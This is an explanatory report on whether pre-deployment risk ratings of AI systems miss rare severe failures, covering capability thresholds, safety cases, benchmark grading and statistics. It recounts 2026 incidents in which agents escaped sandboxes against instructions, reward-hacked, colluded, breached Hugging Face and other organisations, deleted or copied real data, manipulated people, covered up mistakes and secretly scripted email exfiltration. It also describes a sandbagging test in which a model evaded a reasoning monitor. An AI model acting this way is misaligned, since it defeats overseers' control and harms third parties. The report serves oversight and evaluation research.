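# Do pre-deployment risk ratings miss rare severe failures of AI systems?

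## How does an AI system come to be rated low risk?

A pre-deployment risk rating is a judgement, made before an AI system's release, of how likely and how severe its harms are. The developer usually makes it, sometimes with help from outside evaluators, and publishes it as a level, a grade or a statement that the system has or has not crossed a threshold. The rating affects whether the system is released, which safeguards come with it and who gets its strongest features. Evaluators test the system for a limited time, on tasks they chose, but millions of people may then use it for purposes nobody tested. A system can therefore get a low rating from an honest evaluation and still, on rare occasions, do great damage. Medicine has the same difficulty, since many of the worst outcomes occur among patients with low risk scores.

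An *evaluation* is a test in which testers give a system questions, coding tasks or staged situations and score its responses by a set rule. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its evaluations and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September 2026, covers evaluations that include conversations about self-harm, attempts to trick the model and questions about laboratory virology. A *risk threshold* is a limit that the developer sets in advance. If a system crosses it, the developer must add stronger safeguards or delay release. A "low risk" rating usually means that the system stayed below such a threshold, and is seldom an estimate of how often something will go wrong.

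### Likelihood and severity

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead a system to do harm, and risk as the probability and severity of that hazard becoming reality. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model whose biased answers harm some groups more than others. She rates the severity "Critical", because the harm may include injuries to several people, and the likelihood "Occasional", which she puts between one in a thousand and one in ten.

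A hazard matrix assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. The one below comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, which Khlaaf recommends as a base for AI risk frameworks.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
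| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Khlaaf's biased model is rated "Serious". A catastrophic hazard (the left-hand column) is never rated "Low", however improbable it is. Engineers eliminate the hazard if they can. Otherwise, they reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the responsible authority must formally accept the remaining risk. Rare, severe failures therefore remain under consideration. AI developers mostly rate their systems in other ways.

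Severity also needs a cut-off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. An accident that killed two hundred people would meet only the second threshold. A rating of "low risk of severe harm" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which threshold applies.

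### Ruling a capability out

OpenAI's ratings depend on what a model can do. The company tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two capability levels in each, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. "Critical" here ranks an ability, not a harm as in the matrix above. OpenAI dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", in April 2025 because they had played no part in its decisions. A model that might once have been rated "low" is now classed only as below High.

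The procedure starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand at which the model may have reached the level in question. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tooling, because a determined attacker would try to do the same. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model reached that level, find that it did not, or ask for a deeper study. If no test reached its indicative threshold, the committee may recommend nothing further. The scores inform the finding, but the framework also allows "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the committee's recommendations.

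To decide whether GPT-6 Astra reached the High level in biology, for example, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory skill, with human experts' scores as the benchmark. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, above both the experts' average of 22.1% and the threshold of 31%. It also passed the threshold on a set about unpublished protocols (48.44% against 36.4%) but missed it on a set about published ones (41.36% against 54%). On 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This put Astra above the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated the model as High.

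For the Critical level, OpenAI used four prediction tasks to test whether Astra could help an expert build a new kind of biological threat or carry out all the engineering work without people.

| What the model must predict | Indicative threshold | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell assemble | rank correlation of 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single mutations change a human protein's function | mean R² of 0.60 | 0.40 |
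| Which bat coronaviruses enter cells through which mammals' receptors | composite score of 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next as a bacterial virus and a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) evolve together | error of 9.40 or less | 12.58 |

All four scores fell below their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat Astra as Critical in biology. Ruling out a capability this way is only as reliable as the thresholds and the tasks. OpenAI says it was difficult to set thresholds for the three newer tasks, and it relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also proxies. As OpenAI points out, ranking how existing viruses enter cells differs from designing a new virus, and a model might do badly at the ranking but better at the design.

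In cybersecurity, the finding was the opposite. A model is rated Critical there if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. The uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security controls and pause internal work with the model that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the definition. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then, as Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,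 but the September rating still used the existing definition.

The evidence behind the second step combines test scores with expert opinion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI distrusted that score because the flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating-system kernel without hints. OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, and after 12 more hours it had one on the official release. Astra had a working exploit for the kernel within 12 hours.

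In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. One browser and one kernel are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether the definition applied, and it decided that it did. A less cautious committee could have left the model at High with the same scores.

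This procedure never estimates the probability of a severe event. OpenAI counts correct answers and working exploits, and uses judgment to set the thresholds and decide how well the proxies indicate capability. The rating thus uses capability as a stand-in for likelihood. A model that truly cannot do something will not do it even once in a billion uses, but knowing that a model can do something doesn't indicate how often it will. The approach also doesn't address harms that need no special ability, such as an agent deleting the wrong database.

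A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities supports a low risk rating only if testers have seen the model's full capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may bring out more later. A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to escape detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, whereas the monitor caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was told to sandbag, the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted, but evidence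 that it can still weakens any rating that rests on a low score.

Many of the percentages in system cards that look like failure rates do not estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A 2% failure rate on such a set might correspond to a far smaller rate in daily use. The set might also contain nothing that resembles a rare, severe failure.

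### A verdict in words

Some ratings are based on a long written argument. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this method to rate alignment risk, which is the risk that a model does serious damage by acting on aims its developer did not intend. In its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, Anthropic examined how the model might contribute to a catastrophe, explained why it thought each route was unlikely, and judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible. Its reasons draw on tests and monitoring, and it reached the rating by considering them together, without a formula.

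"Very low" describes likelihood, which a capability threshold does not, but it has no numerical scale. One reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million, and that difference matters greatly when the outcome is a catastrophe. OpenAI uses similar language for models that have crossed a threshold. *Path to Astra* states the company's belief that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. That judgment is backed by an internal Safeguards Report, of which the public gets a summary. Under the Preparedness Framework, the full report should assess the remaining risk, but a numerical estimate is not required.

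The formal version of such an argument is a safety case, a structured chain of claims and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases too, along with a safety review before each new stage as a model moves from research to employee use to public release.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outsiders have since scrutinized. DeepMind set out to show that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims at odds with its developers' intentions. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini fell short, and DeepMind described such models as "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm.

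Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months checking DeepMind's safety case by the standards of older safety-critical industries, and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found no definition of severe harm, no classification of harms by type, likelihood or detectability, no target level of risk, and no estimate of the risk that remained. DeepMind had described three threats (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions) in narrative form, with no structured or numerical assessment of severity or probability, the two axes of the hazard matrix. To continue, the reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm: more than $1 billion of losses, more than a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties.

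They also disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code, sent more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. (Only the CrowdStrike losses would count as severe under the reviewers' own definition.) Both were accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary controls. An AI system with the same access can presumably cause such an accident too, and a rating based only on stealthy intent will miss that risk.

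Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. Their review was limited because they had little contact with DeepMind and worked from published documents. They could not establish whether the safety case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only research, and they held it to the standard of a release decision, which is harsh if it was research. They also credited DeepMind with being more explicit than most developers, which suggests that less explicit ratings would fare no better.

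### A grade from the share of failing responses

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs computing benchmarks, grades chat systems by the share of their responses that violate its benchmark's rules. Version 1.0 of the benchmark, AILuminate, from December 2024, covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and bad specialist advice. The official test consists of about 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. Another 12,000 prompts are public, for practice. The system receives each prompt once, and a group of language models judges whether each response violates the rules.

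Four of the five grades are relative to a reference system built from small open models. A system is "Poor" if its share of violating responses is more than three times the reference's, "Fair" if it is between one and a half and three times, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times, and "Very Good" if it is below half. Only "Excellent" has an absolute cut-off, which requires fewer than 0.1% of responses to violate the rules, or fewer than 12 responses on 12,000 prompts.

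People still make judgements in AILuminate, but they make them earlier, when they choose the hazards, write the prompts and train the grader. The count of rule-breaking answers then determines the grade. AILuminate is the only one of these ratings that produces a rate, but it is the rate of rule-breaking answers to prompts designed to provoke them, and a careless tip about medication counts as much as usable help with a weapon. The grade includes no separate estimate for severe events, so an "Excellent" system's few failures could be in the mildest categories or the worst. How much a few observed failures can reveal about rarer ones is a statistical question.

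### System, interaction, patient

The risk ratings in this report apply to a system, an interaction or a patient. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind rate a whole *system*, giving each model a single rating that covers everything it will do after release. A filter that checks each request as it arrives rates an *interaction*, which may be a single query or a full conversation. A doctor rates a *patient*, for instance by scoring the chance of death within a month. AILuminate labels interactions and combines those labels into a grade for the system.

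How well risk ratings can be checked against experience depends on what is being rated. Researchers can compare past scores with outcomes for millions of interactions or thousands of patients. Frontier systems are few, each differs from the last, and each is released once. Researchers therefore don't have a large set of comparable systems, rated low risk and then followed up, from which to estimate how often a low rating proves wrong.

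Some harms can be detected only across several messages or sessions. In its planning for cyber misuse, OpenAI assesses risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns, because a user can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts in steps that are each permissible. The company also reports that in conversations about self-harm and violence, often no single message reveals the danger. A filter that rates one message at a time could rate every message correctly and still fail to stop the harm.

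### How to score the scorer

A score that sorts cases into "worrying" and "low risk" can make two kinds of error, whatever unit it scores, and a small table can show both. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 interactions include 10 severe failures, and a classifier flags 108 of the interactions for review.

| | Severe failure | No severe failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 100 | 108 |
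| Not flagged (the low-risk group) | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of events that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-events that it does not flag, here 9,890 of 9,990, or about 99%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are events, here 8 of 108, or 7.4%. So a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity still raises more than twelve false alarms for every event it flags. This happens because the base rate is so low that about 1% of the non-events is 100 cases, while 80% of the events is only 8.

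Many classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the score at which flagging starts. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a classifier without fixing that threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one failure and one non-failure, in which the failure has the higher score, with ties counting half. The 10 failures and 9,990 non-failures here make 99,900 pairs. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, users can't tell from it how many false alarms they will face.

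*Calibration* means that predicted risks match how often events occur, so about 1% of the cases given a 1% risk should turn out to be events. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. One that assigned 0.1% to every interaction in the table would have the overall rate exactly right but an AUROC of 0.5, because it could not tell cases apart. A low rating can also be correct for a group that includes severe failures. The unflagged row could accurately be called "low risk", although 2 of its 9,892 interactions, about 0.02%, end badly.

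## What counts as a miss, and have low-rated systems failed severely?

A *miss* is a severe failure in a case rated low risk. A miss does not by itself prove the rating wrong, as the two unflagged failures in the invented table show. Misses can happen in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

In a *bad draw*, the rating was correct and the unlikely event happened anyway. If each of 1,000 systems has a 0.1% chance of severe failure, about one should fail. The developer of the system that fails doesn't need to correct its estimate, but may decide that 0.1% was too much risk to accept.

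An *underestimated rate* is a miss in which the developer tested for a known failure but put its probability too low. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) might delete files without permission in one of 10,000 short test tasks but in one of 100 day-long tasks. Longer or more realistic tests would improve the estimate.

An *untested failure* is a kind of failure that no test was designed to look for. Running more of the same tests would not help, because none of them could detect it. Someone has to think of the failure or see it happen before anyone can design a test for it.

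### Telling them apart

A single severe failure rarely proves that a rating was wrong, but it is some evidence that it was. Suppose evaluators are 99% sure that a system's chance of severe failure in its first year is 1 in 10,000, and allow a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. A severe failure that year is a hundred times more likely under the higher figure. If one happens, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the lower figure fall from 99:1 to 99:100, and the evaluators should think the two figures about equally likely. They could learn much more from a long record of similar systems with the same rating, but no such record exists for frontier AI.

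To show that a developer underestimated a rate, an investigator needs an estimate from before the event and a later rate for the same behaviour, counted in the same way. The investigator should also look for the reason, which may be that users set longer tasks than the testers did or that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra.

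The evidence that a failure was untested is that no earlier evaluation covered anything like it. The model may also still pass those evaluations when testers rerun them. Training records help too, since a gradual rise in misbehaviour would have given the developer something to measure, while a sudden change might not have. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to examine such matters after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, its questions include which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly.

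Whether a failure counts as a miss can depend on how broadly the investigator describes it. "An agent did something unauthorised" covers most of what went wrong in 2026, and developers already knew of that risk. "Agents in separate tests pooled their work and broke into another company" is so specific that no earlier test was likely to match it. It is fairer to ask whether any existing test would have detected the behaviour if it had occurred during the test.

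### Four cases from 2026

| Case | Rating beforehand | Did it cover such an event? | What happened | Severity | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | None for release; existing evaluations had not captured the behaviour | No | The model left its sandbox and published results against instructions | Low | Untested failure |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | None for the main research model; High in cybersecurity for GPT-5.6 Sol | Only the ability to attack | Agents compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI | Serious, but below published thresholds for severe harm | Cheating at an underestimated rate, plus untested collaboration |
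| Anthropic's four test incidents | "Very low but not negligible" sabotage risk for the released Opus 4.6; none for release of a research model | No | Models read or deleted real data, and real systems installed a malicious package | Serious for those affected | Untested failure of the test set-up |
| UK AISI's 122 runs | High in cybersecurity for GPT-5.6 Sol | Only the ability to attack | 19 actions involving social engineering | No reported damage | Unclear |

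The public accounts of these four cases mention no deaths and no losses near $1 billion, so none is known to meet either of OpenAI's published thresholds for severe harm. Several also involved models without a release rating. So none is a confirmed miss, and the last column describes what each would be if someone had rated the activity low risk.

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI designed one internal model to work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what the model did when staff began to use it. During a public contest to train a small language model quickly, staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, a messaging service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to publish on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The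 model spent an hour getting out of its *sandbox*, an isolated computer meant to contain it, and then published its results on GitHub. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a control blocked it.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met such obstacles. A test that ends within minutes cannot detect a failure that takes an hour, which supports OpenAI's description of these failures as novel and missing from its evaluations. But "novel" is OpenAI's own word, and disobeying an instruction is an old problem, so the new element was mainly persistence.

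OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual release, because limited and monitored access let the company see the problem and pause. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had observed no serious circumvention.

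This is good evidence that limited use can reveal what tests leave out, but weaker evidence that it keeps the consequences inside the company. The contest entry had already reached the public, and other entrants adopted its method. Little harm followed because it was only a contest entry. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the event.

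### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in software. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, reached the internet and searched for answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts their number at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

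According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

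The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it had no release rating that could be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but OpenAI had rated it High in cybersecurity, so its involvement hardly counts as a miss. However, OpenAI also judged the tests safe enough to run, and the evidence suggests two kinds of error in that judgement.

Part of the agents' behaviour was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that rates of complex cheating had risen during one of the model's training runs. The tasks made the problem worse, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had the data to see that the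 problem was growing but analysed them only afterwards, which is consistent with it having underestimated the rate of a known behaviour.

Collaboration between agents on separate tasks looks more like an untested failure. OpenAI discovered only during its investigation that agents without collaboration tools had, in rare cases, found ways to work together during training. One of the outside investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected such an attack. But the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, which sued OpenAI in November, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The court has not yet tested that claim.

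OpenAI's own timeline partly supports Bonta's view. An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI may not have foreseen the collaboration in April, but someone at the company had seen it by June. From then on, the problem was a failure to pass on and act on information, which better evaluations alone would not have fixed.

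Little independent evidence exists about this period. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The records that would best show whether the failure was untested or its rate was underestimated are from May and June, outside those dates, so the classification depends mostly on OpenAI's account.

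OpenAI points out that these tests ran without the protections its customers' systems have. In an evaluation built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

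The July events therefore can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT would attack a stranger's server. Even if attacks were a hundred times rarer per task, the expected number would be the same if customers ran a hundred times as many comparable tasks. The incident also showed that a rating made just before release comes too late to prevent harm during testing. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the intrusion to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

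### Tests connected to the real internet

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) added a fourth case in September. All four occurred during cybersecurity evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on a third party's system. Opus 4.7, whose target was an invented company, got into a real one with a similar name, where it copied users' data and erased records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its task and then withdrew. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

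In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout distinguishes cases like these from escapes. Some of the models in that summer's incidents had broken through their isolation, while others had been told they were in a simulation but had an open route to the internet. A model that attacks what it takes for a practice target is doing roughly what its testers asked, and the people who set up the test made the first mistake.

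Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" rating for Opus 4.6 covered catastrophes that might happen because the model had aims the company did not intend. The incident involved a badly configured test, which the rating did not cover, so it doesn't show that the rating was wrong. It was closer to the ordinary accidents that Barrett and colleagues found DeepMind's safety case had left out.

Anthropic rated the alignment risk of a later model, Claude Opus 5, "very low" and that of Claude Opus 5.5 "low". Neither rating comes with a probability, so counting incidents can't show which was better calibrated.

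In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had resorted to *social engineering*, or manipulating people to get information or access. Hindustan Times gives 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how likely the two models are to manipulate people would also require the number of runs for each. The share of the 122 runs that included such an action may be below 16%, because several of the 19 actions may have come from a single run.

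### Disclosures from September to November

In September, OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. According to Mother Jones, they included cases of models covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet without permission.

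On 20 September, according to California's complaint, another OpenAI agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours. By then, unauthorised internet access could no longer count as an untested failure. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI either still underestimated how often its new controls would fail or had accepted the remaining risk.

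In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two of them as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 18 November it added a case in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure caused a failure that evaluators could easily not think to test for.

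Other developers' models were also involved in incidents. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached the police, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

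Some checks did work. ABC News reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Lists of incidents leave out these successes of pre-release ratings because the failures were prevented.

The most serious allegations about released systems concern ordinary chatbot use. At least eight states have sued OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Their claims include that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. A single death is a severe failure by ordinary standards, though it falls far below OpenAI's thresholds for catastrophe. OpenAI now tests its models on conversations about self-harm. If a death were proven to involve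 a model that had passed those tests, either OpenAI had underestimated the rate of such failures or the estimate was sound and a rare failure occurred by chance. To tell which, investigators would need to know how many comparable conversations had ended safely.

In November, OpenAI also gave four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the evaluators, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

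### Counting incidents

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these disclosures, because a complete count of failures and a count of the occasions on which one could have happened are both missing.

California's complaint claims that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also reports the larger figure. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. In a reply reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that every major AI laboratory has the same problem.

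The total may be much larger under a looser definition. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most are not public, and according to *Mother Jones* they are not known to have caused tangible harm. The law does little to make such incidents public. A legal commentator quoted in *Transformer* concluded that even the Hugging Face intrusion would seemingly not be reportable under the frontier-AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

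Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. For example, Transluce reported in late September that agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, so an incident count made over the summer would not have included them. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

The missing denominator, the total number of runs or uses, matters just as much. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 test runs would be one in 1,250, but in 10 million runs they would be one in 125,000. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up about 8% from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. If people's use of agents also grew by about 8% between the two periods, the rate of reported incidents per use did not rise.

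### Risks that developers write down

A larger body of evidence is relevant to untested failures because it shows which harms developers think of. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 *model cards*, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face, as they stood in July 2024. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the default template in place. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many copied from one card to another. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

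The language model GPT-4o extracted the risks and sorted them into seven categories. Its results matched those of human annotators on 90% of a sample for extraction and 84% for sorting. The researchers then compared all 37,401 mentions with 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks and with the 869 incidents, mostly from news reports, that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025.

Developers wrote most about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of recorded incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37% compared with 24%). These two categories accounted for just over half of the incidents, so developers' main concerns were reasonable. The other five categories were as follows.

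| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on human behaviour that is hard for researchers to predict and even harder for developers.

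The study compares shares of text with shares of news, which limits what it can show about ratings. It does not check whether individual models' cards left out harms that those models later caused, so it yields no miss rate. Most of the cards come from a public repository where anyone can upload a model, and few developers there have procedures like OpenAI's. News outlets are also more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow loss of jobs, and the shares do not measure severity. The figures are still good evidence that developers as a group write little about some harms that occur often.

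Incident records have gaps too. Rao and colleagues' subcategory for AI systems that pursue their own goals comes closest to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It made up less than 1% of both developers' mentions and recorded incidents. Someone using past incidents to decide what to test in early 2025 would have ranked it near the bottom.

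## What does a test without failures prove?

If an evaluator runs 10,000 tests and sees no severe failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure can easily fail to appear in 10,000 tests. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result.

### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability that one interaction ends in a severe failure. Assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. Each test then has a 1 − p chance of being clean, and the chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

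(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. (This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, which nobody can calculate without some view of the rate before the test.)

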